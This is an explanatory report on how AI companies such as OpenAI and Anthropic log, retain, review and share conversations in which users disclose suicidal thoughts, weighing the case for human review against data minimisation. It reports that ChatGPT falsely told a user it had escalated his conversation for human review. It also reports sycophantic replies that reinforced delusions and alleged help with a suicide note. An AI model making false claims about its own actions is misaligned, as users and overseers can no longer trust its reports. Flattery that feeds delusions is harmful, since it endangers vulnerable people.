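# Safety logs and the privacy of people who tell AI systems they are in distress

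## What gets recorded when someone tells a chatbot they are in distress

A safety log is any record an AI company keeps to check how its system handled a risky conversation. It can be a full transcript, or just a score, a reviewer's note or an addition to a weekly count. Some of the most sensitive entries concern distress disclosures, messages in which a person tells an AI system about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or another mental health crisis. People send these messages to general-purpose chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The companies do not market these products as health care, but many people use them that way. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* cited a survey by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a US think tank, in which 3 in 10 adults said they used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health.

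People disagree about what should happen to the records. Some want companies to keep them and have trained staff read them, because a company that cannot see where its system failed has little chance of fixing it. Privacy advocates answer that a stranger can read a stored conversation, a court can demand it and a thief can copy it. They also worry about a chilling effect, in which people hold back lawful speech because they fear that someone is watching or recording. Others would apply rules like those for a therapist's notes. A more technical group hopes that companies can learn from the conversations without any person reading them.

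### The scale

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. CTV News reported that OpenAI reached 900 million weekly users in late February 2026. At that size, 0.15% is 1.35 million people a week, the figure NPR also gives. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, OpenAI has since claimed more than 1 billion weekly users, which would mean more than 1.5 million people a week if the rate is unchanged.

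Neither number is very reliable. The rate dates from October 2025, and OpenAI called it an initial analysis that might change materially as its definitions and users changed. It also covers only explicit signs. When OpenAI counted messages instead of people and included implicit signs, it found them in 0.05% of all messages. It also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users, but the groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people twice.

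### One message through ChatGPT

ChatGPT is a convenient example because OpenAI has publicly described most of the steps. Dana, an invented user, is an adult in Ohio with an ordinary personal account. Some months ago, Dana named a sister in the settings as a trusted contact, someone OpenAI may alert in a crisis. Late one night, Dana types, "I keep thinking about killing myself and I haven't told anyone."

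The first record is the transcript. It contains Dana's words, the reply and everything else in the same chat, which can be a lot. NPR reported the case of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend asked to see her laptop and found a ChatGPT conversation nearly 1,800 pages long. Rottenberg had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that she had kept from her parents, her friend and her therapist. She had also used it for recipes, cover letters and puppy names. Anyone who reads a transcript like that for safety reasons also sees the unrelated parts.

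Next, a model called a classifier scores messages for signs of a given risk. When a score passes a threshold, the conversation is flagged. One exchange can produce more than one score. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explained that the company also runs classifiers over ChatGPT's replies and blocks the ones that go against its safety training.

Many flags will be wrong, even with a good classifier, because few users show the signs it looks for. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a classifier caught 90% of the users who show real signs and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else (both rates are invented), then among 900 million users it would flag about 1.2 million correctly and about 9 million by mistake. Roughly seven flags in eight would be wrong. If it wrongly flagged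 only 0.1% of everyone else, mistakes would still make up over 40% of all flags. A collection of flagged chats may therefore include many from novelists, nurses and worried friends.

A model may also write a short note about Dana's message for use in later chats. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI calls these notes safety summaries and says only that it keeps them for "a limited time". Dana cannot opt out by turning off ChatGPT's memory, because the safety features that draw on earlier conversations stay on, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

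The chatbot's reply to Dana becomes part of the transcript. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help: 988, the national crisis line, in the United States; the Samaritans in Britain; and an international directory of helplines elsewhere. Other companies do similar things. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, which grew out of a March 2026 workshop with AI companies and clinicians, sorts the responses now in use into six types, from hotline referrals to therapeutic techniques such as grounding.

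Someone who works for the company may then read the conversation if it was flagged or sampled, which is called human review. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes the steps in Dana's case. If the automated systems flag that Dana may be talking about suicide in a way that indicates a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells Dana that it may notify the sister. Only after that can the conversation go to a trained reviewer. If the reviewer agrees that the situation may be serious, the sister gets a brief message. OpenAI said when it launched the feature that a person reviews every notification before it goes out, and that it aims to do this in under an hour.

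This step produces a record of the reviewer's decision. Any well-run review system would also log which employee opened the conversation and when. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes reviewers' access as limited, confined to secure systems and subject to confidentiality rules. It does not mention how long the company keeps a log of who looked, or whether a user can see it.

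Records of this kind can last long after the event. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers examined it. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, because it had found no credible and imminent planning. The account belonged to the person who later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada. OpenAI described these events in a letter to a Canadian minister in February 2026. The case concerned danger to others, but it shows that the company could still reconstruct the flag, the review and the reason for its decision eight months after the ban.

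It is much less clear whether anyone reads the message of an adult who has no trusted contact. OpenAI promises on its help page that without the notice "the conversation will not be sent for human review". Yet OpenAI also says, in a post mostly about violence, that trained personnel assess accounts or conversations flagged by its systems, but does not promise there to warn the user first. The help page's promise most likely covers only the trusted-contact route, though a user could reasonably think it applies generally.

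Whatever the rule, reviewers can read only a small fraction of the conversations. At five minutes each, 1.35 million conversations would take 112,500 hours a week, the work of about 2,800 full-time staff, but OpenAI's spokesperson described the reviewers to NPR as a small team. For most people who write what Dana wrote, probably only software processes the message.

The alert also creates a record about the sister. OpenAI stores a trusted contact's name and email address, sometimes their phone number, and whether they accepted, declined or ignored the invitation. It keeps this information for as long as it needs it to run the feature, and keeps some of it longer for legal, security or abuse-prevention reasons.

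Last, Dana is included in an aggregate count. OpenAI had to measure real conversations to estimate the 0.15%. Such a count reveals almost nothing about any one person, and it can remain after all the other records are gone.

### How long the companies keep it

The next morning Dana deletes the chat. How much that achieves depends on the retention period, the time for which a company keeps a record before deleting it. The table gives the consumer rules for ChatGPT and Claude as of late 2026, from the companies' own help pages: OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, with its page on temporary chats, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

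| Service | Record | How long the company keeps it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Saved or archived chat | Until the user deletes it |
| ChatGPT | Chat the user deletes | Up to 30 days more, with exceptions for security, legal duties and chats already de-identified |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Temporary chat | A copy for up to 30 days, for safety purposes |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Chat the user deletes | Up to 30 days more in back-end storage |
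| Claude | Chat the user allows Anthropic to train on | Up to 5 years, de-identified |
| Claude | Chat flagged as violating the Usage Policy | Up to 2 years |
| Claude | Safety scores for a flagged chat | Up to 7 years |
| Claude | Data tied to feedback, such as a thumbs-down | 5 years |

The 30 days start when the user deletes the chat. A chat that Dana never deletes stays in the ChatGPT account indefinitely, as Rottenberg's did. Once OpenAI has de-identified a chat, by removing names and other details that point to a person, and cut its link to the account, deleting the chat no longer removes that copy. Anthropic's training setting applies only to chats that a user starts or resumes after switching it on. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but does not undo its effect on models that have already trained on it or on training runs in progress.

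People may not expect the retention period in the feedback row. Someone who presses the thumbs-down button after getting a poor answer in a crisis helps the company, but also starts a five-year retention period for the data that goes with the complaint.

Both companies make an exception for legal duties. The most important so far has been the legal hold, a duty to preserve records for a lawsuit even if they would normally be deleted. A US court imposed one on OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI also lets eligible enterprise customers retrieve temporary chats for 30 days, so an employee who picks that mode for privacy may be writing something their employer can read.

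### Whether distress counts as a violation

Whether Anthropic keeps a Claude user's chat for 30 days or two years depends on whether its automated systems flag the chat as violating its Usage Policy. Anthropic does not say on its retention page whether a disclosure of distress can trigger a flag. A person breaks no obvious rule by writing that they want to die, so the disclosure alone does not seem to be a violation. A request for help carrying out self-harm looks more like one, and people in crisis sometimes send both in the same chat.

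Anthropic applies the longer retention period to anything flagged, without requiring a person to confirm that the flag was right. Read literally, the policy means that Anthropic keeps the text for two years and the score for seven even when the flag is a false alarm. Anthropic may clear mistaken flags early in practice, but it doesn't commit to doing so there.

OpenAI, by contrast, gives no separate retention period for flagged chats and relies on an exception for "security or legal obligations", which has no upper time limit. It also lists no period for scores or reviewers' decisions. The company may not regard distress as misconduct. One of its posts lists uses that its policies may prohibit, including threats, harassment and weapons development but not self-harm, and discusses users in distress separately, as people to support. The post was about violence, though, so the omission is weak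 evidence.

Neither company gives someone in Dana's position a way to work out which retention period applies. Anthropic at least publishes figures for the worse case, though it reserves the right to keep data longer for legal reasons, disputes and enforcement. Each company could resolve the uncertainty with one sentence stating whether disclosing suicidal thoughts can trigger longer storage.

### Who outside the company hears about it

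OpenAI has separate processes for alerting outsiders to danger to others and danger to the user. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not specified a target, a means and a time. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that the company counted more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no breakdown by outcome or place. OpenAI has promised more data in its first community safety report, due in early 2027.

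OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* describes how the company notifies parents when a teenager with a linked account appears to be in distress. Software detects prompts that indicate a serious self-harm concern, a small team of reviewers looks for signs of acute distress, and the parent gets a notice by text message, email or push notification, with links to sources of help. Parents cannot read the chats. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also notified them if it bans the teen's account over conversations about violence.

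In October 2026 an outside test, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, raised doubts about whether these alerts arrive. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents, and no alert came. They received alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), OpenAI objected that a link takes several hours to become active and that the testers had not waited long enough. Tom Siegel, who led the work, replied that several of the accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alert.

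The Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, inferred that the alerts depend more on accumulated history than on how serious a message is. If that is right, it affects what is stored as well as how reliable the alerts are, because an alert that relies on weeks of earlier chats requires someone to keep those chats, or at least their scores.

Adults can choose a trusted contact, as Dana did. OpenAI allows one per account. The contact must also be an adult and must accept within a week, and the feature does not work in business or school workspaces. The alert says only that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way, and includes no part of the chat. Users must find the setting beforehand. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that sign-up did not mention the setting when a producer created an account, and that the voice version at first replied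 that it saw no such feature. OpenAI told NPR that trusted contacts were not yet available in voice and that adoption had been good, but gave no numbers.

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", out of respect for people's privacy. That policy appears to be in place today. The April 2026 post still describes contacting the police about imminent harm to others and a parent or trusted contact about distress. Neither of the current help pages on the parent and trusted-contact alerts lists the police as a recipient.

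It is unclear whether OpenAI would contact emergency services about a teenager at risk. When it launched parental controls in September 2025, OpenAI said in *Introducing parental controls* that it was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. Its current help page describes no such step. The word "currently" in the 2025 statement also leaves the company free to change its policy, and the referral total has no breakdown that would confirm that every case concerned harm to others.

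The policy has limits even if OpenAI follows it strictly. Someone who threatens to kill a partner and then themselves falls under the rule for harm to others, and the referral would presumably include what they said about suicide. The policy also covers only what OpenAI discloses voluntarily. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, plus 28 emergency requests.

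### How long, who, and for what

Most arguments about these records concern three questions, the first of which is how long a company should keep them. Data minimisation, the principle of collecting and keeping only what a stated purpose needs, favours short periods, though a purpose such as studying failures discovered months later can justify long ones. The shortest period on offer is zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request. Some business customers already have this arrangement, but Dana's personal account does not.

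The second is who may see the logs. At present, that can include a reviewer at the company, and a judge or police officer with the required legal paperwork. Some proposals would narrow the list by law, through a privilege, a legal rule that keeps certain confidential communications out of evidence. Others would use hardware, processing chats in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read.

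The third is what the records are for. Secondary use means using a record for something other than answering the person, such as training a new model, doing research or changing the product. Companies often de-identify records before such use, but re-identification remains a risk because a chat that mentions a small town, an uncommon illness and a sister's job may point to one person even with every name removed. Where researchers need only totals, a company can apply differential privacy, which adds measured random noise to a result so that it barely depends on any one person's data. The company could then publish roughly how many people wrote something like Dana's message in a given week without letting anyone work out from the figure whether Dana was among them.

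## The case for keeping the records and having people read them

Bereaved parents, former AI company researchers and clinicians are among those who make this case, though few make all of it and some ask for only part of what it supports. Their combined argument is that a chatbot's failure in a conversation about suicide or delusion can lead to a death. Such failures often build up over weeks, so they may not be evident from a single message. Only the company can see enough conversations to know how common they are, and if it deletes the records, it can't learn from a failure or be held accountable for it.

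### Two deaths

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. In their *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI, his parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, advised him against confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a note. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. Both sides say ChatGPT suggested that he get help, but the complaint alleges that it then carried on with the conversation.

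Sophie Rottenberg's log is harder to judge because many of ChatGPT's replies were reasonable. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, quotes from it in The New York Times' *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025). Around early November 2024, Rottenberg wrote that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving, and ChatGPT urged her to contact someone right away. In December she told her parents that she was suicidal, but she presented the crisis as passing and said they didn't have to worry. Only the chat contained the fuller account, including a date. NPR adds that ChatGPT twice refused to write a suicide note for her, then wrote one the third time she asked.

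Reiley asks whether the chatbot should have been programmed to report the danger to someone who could have stepped in, which is more a question about alerts than about storage. A psychologist's reading of the log supports human review more directly. NPR showed the log to Ursula Whiteside, who runs a non-profit for people with suicidal thoughts, and she concluded that ChatGPT had responded to Rottenberg's requests but not necessarily to her state of mind. ChatGPT also never explored why Rottenberg was keeping her suicidal thoughts from her therapist. An automated check for whether each reply mentioned a crisis line could have passed much of this conversation.

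There are other such cases. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, counted nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The count can't show how many of the crises the chatbot caused or how many other people it helped, but it is enough to make the argument's first claim credible.

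### Failures that build up over weeks

Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in 2025 believing that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. ChatGPT encouraged both beliefs. He talked with it for 300 hours, around 14 hours a day, and stopped believing them with help from a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI after four years, then read the entire transcript of more than a million words with Brooks's permission.

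Adler also ran ChatGPT's side of the conversation through a set of classifiers that OpenAI had built with researchers at MIT and made public earlier that year. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of the scored replies showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was special. Any one of those replies might look like ordinary politeness, so a reviewer would need a long stretch of the transcript, or at least of the scores, to notice that the chatbot almost never disagreed.

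The Raines allege a similar build-up. They say OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content, with 181 scoring above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. On his last night he uploaded a photograph of his preparations, which, according to the complaint, the system scored at 0% for self-harm risk. If these figures are right, the record of the previous four months would have given a reviewer plenty of reason to act, even though that image and its score alone would have given none.

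The complaint presents the scores as something OpenAI's systems recorded at the time, but it doesn't explain how the family's lawyers obtained them. OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so the lawyers may have scored the messages afterwards. If so, the scores would show what OpenAI could have known, but not that it had them on file.

Either way, a company that erased everything after 30 days could not have seen most of the rise from December to April. But a weekly count of flags on the account would have been enough to show it. This part of the argument therefore supports keeping scores for months more strongly than keeping every word.

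OpenAI conceded in August 2025, on the day the Raines first sued, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It said ChatGPT might offer a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then break its own rules many messages later. The complaint also cites test results from OpenAI's documentation for a later model, GPT-5. GPT-4o, the model Raine used, handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time when each test was a single question, but only 73.5% of the time when the tests had several rounds of conversation.

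### What 19 people's logs contained

Researchers outside the companies have rarely been able to read conversations of this kind in full. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) did so for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. From September 2025 to January 2026, they ran an online survey in which people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them could upload their chats. They also got logs through the Human Line Project, a non-profit support community, which had identifying details removed first. After excluding unusable files and logs with no sign of delusion, they had 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people.

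The team drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient. Nearly 400,000 messages were too many to code by hand, so they had a language model do it and compared its answers with their own on 560 messages. Its answers matched theirs 77.9% of the time. For the most sensitive codes, two of the researchers read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 as expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, but only 82 of 133 as expressing violent thoughts towards others. The model alone would have wrongly attributed violent thoughts to users 51 times, which is a strong argument for having a person check a flag before anyone acts on it. However, reading only the flagged messages does not reveal what the model missed.

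When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged their feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9% it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. It did worse with violent thoughts, encouraging or facilitating them a third of the time (one passage in the paper gives 17%). More than 70% of the chatbot's messages contained some form of flattery or agreement. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average.

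That last result is a correlation. Romantic talk may keep people chatting, or people who were going to chat for hours anyway may be more likely to turn romantic. The percentages describe conversations from a small group who volunteered because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how common such conversations are. The study does show that reading whole logs can turn up specific faults for a company to fix. Moore and colleagues recommend, for example, that general-purpose chatbots stop professing love and claiming to be sentient.

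### Whether donated logs could replace company records

Nineteen people is a tiny sample compared with what a company can examine. OpenAI based its 0.07% estimate for possible psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 people a week, on a sample of its own conversations. The Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, had found its nearly 50 cases one at a time. Psychiatric Times (2025) complained that the evidence on chatbot harms was "necessarily anecdotal" because nobody had monitored them systematically. MIT Media Lab's *The Chatbot Delusion Crisis* describes how researchers without better data simulated more than 2,000 scenarios based on 18 publicly reported cases.

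Volunteers could fill some of the gap by donating their own chats, which would avoid having strangers read them without consent. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right under European data protection law to obtain a copy of their ChatGPT history, then donated it. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so researchers can get long histories this way.

Donated logs can be unrepresentative and incomplete. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) gave users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, a browser tool that let them export their logs and remove sensitive passages before submitting them. The 237 donors had used the service for longer and told it more about themselves than the people who declined. People with higher well-being were less likely to donate. A sample that overrepresents people who are struggling is useful for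 finding failures, but researchers have to correct for this bias before they can estimate how common the failures are. Letting donors redact their logs is fair to them, but it may remove the passages a safety researcher most needs.

Donated datasets also shrink quickly once researchers filter them. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated transcripts from Character.AI and Replika, a companion app, and kept 145 after dropping very short ones and role-play unrelated to the user's real life. The transcripts did not include the settings behind each character, which the company could look up, so the researchers could not tell how much of a bad reply came from the underlying model and how much from a persona written by a user.

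Donation does not remove the privacy risk either. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) used donated histories to build simulated people and then wrote crises into their conversations, so the donors did not have to go through a crisis themselves. The paper warns that long histories can still identify someone after de-identification, and that even the simulated people may preserve recognisable parts of a donor's life.

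People who have died cannot donate their chat logs, although their families sometimes can, and people who deleted their chats may have nothing left to give. An ordinary export of someone's conversations also does not show whether the company's classifiers flagged them or what a reviewer decided. Outsiders can learn much about how a conversation goes wrong from donated logs, but they still depend on the company to find out how often that happens or whether the company noticed.

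Moore and colleagues therefore want companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and public health authorities, through secure repositories. Some clinicians hope to go further and link chats to medical information. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, told MDLinx in *AI-induced psychosis* that a study of chat logs at the university might find markers that predict an acute crisis, which companies could use to restrict access or alert a child's parents.

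### Holding a company to account

When Brooks began to suspect that ChatGPT had misled him, he demanded that it report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". It later said that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was marked for human review as a high-severity incident. These claims were false, as ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether OpenAI's systems had flagged anything. ChatGPT was so insistent that Adler, who knew how the systems worked, contacted OpenAI to ask whether it had gained the ability. The company confirmed that it had not.

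Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts. Nolan reports that, by Adler's account, they sent mostly generic replies, including advice about personalisation settings, and did not pass the case to the company's safety staff. Anyone can check the transcript to see what Brooks was told and when. Without it, people would have had only the word of Brooks, who had recently been deluded, that a chatbot had invented an incident report.

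Adler doubts that companies' own accounts are enough. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes him arguing that companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. An outsider can test a published figure such as OpenAI's 0.07% only if the conversations behind it still exist and someone independent may examine them.

The Raines similarly say in their complaint that OpenAI's role "would have remained hidden forever" if they had not searched their son's devices. OpenAI also relies on the chats, basing its defence on what it calls a full reading of his history. Surviving logs can help either side, and families and state authorities now demand them in legal proceedings.

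In all three cases, however, the transcript came from the user's own account or devices, not from a safety log. If Rottenberg had deleted hers, OpenAI would normally have erased its copy within 30 days, and her family would probably never have learned what she wrote. Her case shows how much a surviving transcript can matter to a family. It is harder to decide whether a company should keep a chat that the user deliberately deleted, because the person may have deleted it so that nobody, including their family, would read it.

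In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against what they called "sycophantic and delusional outputs". A company could meet that demand by changing its model, without keeping more records.

### When nobody acts on the record

The main objection is that a record of harm does not prevent it. The Raine complaint is a strong example. It alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of messages but never stopped a conversation.

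Hill and Valentino-DeVries offer a partial explanation. When the 2025 cases arose, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was "not yet searching" conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Software could therefore score a message without anyone being assigned to follow it up.

Adler answers the objection by saying that companies should measure whether the behaviour they don't want is happening "and then take action around it". In his view, OpenAI had classifiers that could catch the trouble in Brooks's chats but had not connected them to the rest of its safety work. The remedy would be to connect them, since deleting the scores would not have helped Brooks either. OpenAI has since moved in this direction by searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm and sending alerts to parents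 and trusted contacts. How much danger such review catches in practice still needs to be measured.

The reply is weaker where a company already knew enough. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested its technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She found, without reading any user's private chats, that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. Krueger told the Times that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In April 2025, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that a planned update flattered users too much. OpenAI released it anyway because it had done well on usage measures, then withdrew it within days after users complained. More records might not have changed the decision to release it.

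Still, tests have to resemble real use, and the drop from 100% to 73.5% suggests how much a single-question test can miss. Designers of longer tests need some idea of how a three-week conversation like Brooks's unfolds. One employee's concern is also easier to set aside than a finding that half a million users a week may be losing touch with reality.

Some people want human review so that someone can step in to help the user, rather than to learn from the records. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that she would like a trained person to be able to join the conversation and ask what is going on. Moore and colleagues suggest exploring a similar scheme, in which crisis responders would read flagged chats and step in, because many of their participants went through repeated crises and hotline numbers may not have been enough for them.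 Either scheme would need someone to read the conversation within minutes or hours, but would not require the company to keep the transcript for years.

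## The case for keeping as little as possible

If a company can step in during a crisis without keeping the transcript for years, it may not need to keep the transcript at all. Privacy scholars, digital rights groups, confidential helplines and a few chatbot makers hold versions of this view. They argue that storing the conversations of people in distress puts those people at risk for as long as the records exist. They can hold this view and still accept that chatbots sometimes fail people in distress.

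If people talk to chatbots about suicide because they believe no one is listening, a company that reads their chats may lose the disclosures it hopes to learn from. Psychiatric Times' *Chatbot Privacy Is an Oxymoron* (2025) observes that users share things with chatbots that they would never tell another person. Sophie Rottenberg did so, according to NPR, but it is unclear who she believed could read her chats, which weakens her case as evidence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, predicts that without privacy protections people would hold back from using chatbots to seek help. Experiments and surveys can test this prediction.

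Keeping a record also creates the risk that it will get out. Christakis (2026), in the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, identifies four ways this can happen to a stored chat: the company refers it to the police, a government compels its release, an opponent in a lawsuit obtains it, or a breach exposes it. Not having the record prevents all four, whereas better security wouldn't block a court order and a stricter warrant rule wouldn't stop a thief. In a 2014 talk quoted in MetaFilter's *The Internet With a Human Face* (2014), the programmer Maciej Ceglowski compared personal data in general to radioactive waste, which is easy to produce and almost impossible to dispose of.

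Promises about access can also change. In September 2025 Anthropic began asking Claude users whether it could train on their chats and keep them longer. Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* (2025) called this a quiet change, though users could refuse. The study it describes, led by Jennifer King, found that six leading US companies feed users' inputs back into their models. Proton, a Swiss company that sells encrypted email and a chatbot, points out that Google's founders warned about advertising-funded search engines in 1998, and that a decade later Google was using search histories to target ads. Proton has a commercial interest in saying so, but Christakis, in the first part of the study, also asks whether chatbots that carry no advertising today will stay that way.

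No later policy can bring back a chat once a company has deleted every copy, but a company that promises to delete a chat in 30 days may still end up keeping it. The 2025 preservation order against OpenAI covered even chats that users had already asked it to delete. Writing for EFF, Noble (2025) objected in *Copyright Cases Should Not Threaten Chatbot Users' Privacy* that people deserve a right to delete their data. The order is a reason to prefer never storing a chat over storing it briefly.

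### OpenAI's privacy argument is a different one

OpenAI opposed that order too, and later fought a demand for 20 million de-identified conversations in the same copyright litigation. But Ryan Kriger, a former privacy attorney at the US Federal Trade Commission, argued in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data in the first place. He objected to the amount of data OpenAI kept, though he did not expect the newspapers' lawyers to re-identify anyone.

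Even if OpenAI won every dispute of this kind, the chats would still be on its servers, where its reviewers could open them, a thief could copy them and the company could find new uses for them. The privilege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed for chats with AI would leave the same risks. EFF wants police to get a warrant for whatever companies hold, but it also asks legislators to limit what AI companies collect, use, retain and disclose.

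OpenAI can fairly answer that many people want to keep their old chats. Someone who returns after a bad month may not want to explain everything again. Those who favour minimal records therefore have to say which records a company may keep, and for whose benefit.

### Putting each record to the test

A company can apply data minimisation by asking what purpose each record serves, what is the least data that would serve it, and how long the purpose lasts. The purpose has to be narrow. "Improving safety" would justify keeping everything for ever, whereas "noticing that one person's messages have become more alarming since last month" is specific enough for the company to judge whether it needs a record.

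The table applies the test to the records in Dana's case. The periods are rough judgements.

| Record | Narrow purpose | Least data that would serve it | How long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript | Letting Dana continue the chat | Full text that only Dana can read | Until Dana deletes it |
| Transcript | Finding faults in the replies | A small sample, preferably with consent | Weeks, until someone has read it |
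| Classifier scores | Noticing a build-up | A weekly number of flags, without text | A few months |
| Safety summary | Giving context to the next chats | A line or two | Days or weeks |
| Reviewer's decision | Settling a complaint about an alert | Outcome, time and type of reason | Until the time for complaints has passed |
| Log of who opened the chat | Catching staff who pry | Employee, account and time | Longer than the chat |
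| Weekly count of all users | Measuring the scale | One total | Indefinitely |

The company can easily justify keeping the weekly count of all users. It can also justify keeping the log of who opened the chat, which protects Dana and contains nothing Dana said. It can justify keeping scores if it needs them to detect a rise like the one the Raines allege.

Even a record as small as a score can do harm, because a list of accounts with their self-harm scores is health information in a form that anyone can search in seconds. Christakis describes a possible "reverse-prompt warrant", a demand for everyone who typed a given phrase. A list of scores would make it just as easy to ask for everyone above 90%. Someone who wanted to keep as little as possible would store the running count on Dana's own phone.

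Scores also preserve the classifier's mistakes. A company that had kept only the 0% score alleged for Adam Raine's last photograph could not re-examine the photograph with a better classifier. A score for a user's message doesn't show how the chatbot replied, unless the company scores the replies too. Keeping a transcript of every conversation fails the test, but there is a good case for keeping a small sample that the company reads and then deletes.

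Anthropic's long retention periods for flagged chats look hard to defend when a user has only disclosed distress. They may make more sense when a user keeps trying to build a weapon. This difference is a reason to separate the two kinds of flag.

### What helplines keep

Confidential helplines dealt with these choices long before chatbots existed. Samaritans, the charity to which ChatGPT directs people in Britain, does not record phone calls. It keeps copies of emails and online chats until 30 days after the person's last contact, then deletes them automatically. It also logs the time and date of each contact, the concerns the person discussed and, if they offer it, their age and gender. Volunteers cannot see callers' phone numbers or email addresses. Some central staff can access identifying details, but only through a documented process, for example to respond to a police request.

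Samaritans staff and volunteers still check the quality of its work by sometimes listening in on live calls or reading written exchanges, under the same confidentiality rules as the person who answered. So a service can have people review calls without archiving them. A chatbot company could copy part of this by having reviewers read a sample of chats within days and then deleting the text. It would still have to tell users that a stranger might read what they wrote.

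Some helplines keep more. CALM, a British suicide prevention charity, records the topics and outcomes of its contacts to show funders what the service achieves, according to its *Helpline confidentiality policy*. In the United States, Crisis Text Line keeps a record of each conversation, though people can ask it to delete their data by texting "DELETE", according to its *Privacy Policy*. Part of the difference is technical, because conversations with text lines and chatbots are written from the start, while a phone call leaves no transcript unless someone records it.

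### Unwanted rescue

Some people in crisis are more afraid of someone turning up at their door than of being left alone. Samaritans NYC's *24-hour crisis hotline* describes a service that does not use caller ID or trace calls, and will not send police or an ambulance without the caller's consent. Samaritans NYC considers this especially important for people who are new to seeking help or wary of sharing personal information. The policy is easy to keep because the organization does not know where callers are unless they say.

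The British charity Samaritans, however, may share what it holds with the police or emergency services if a child or vulnerable adult is at risk. Its Brighton branch lists further exceptions to confidentiality, including court orders, bomb warnings and concern that callers cannot make a decision for themselves.

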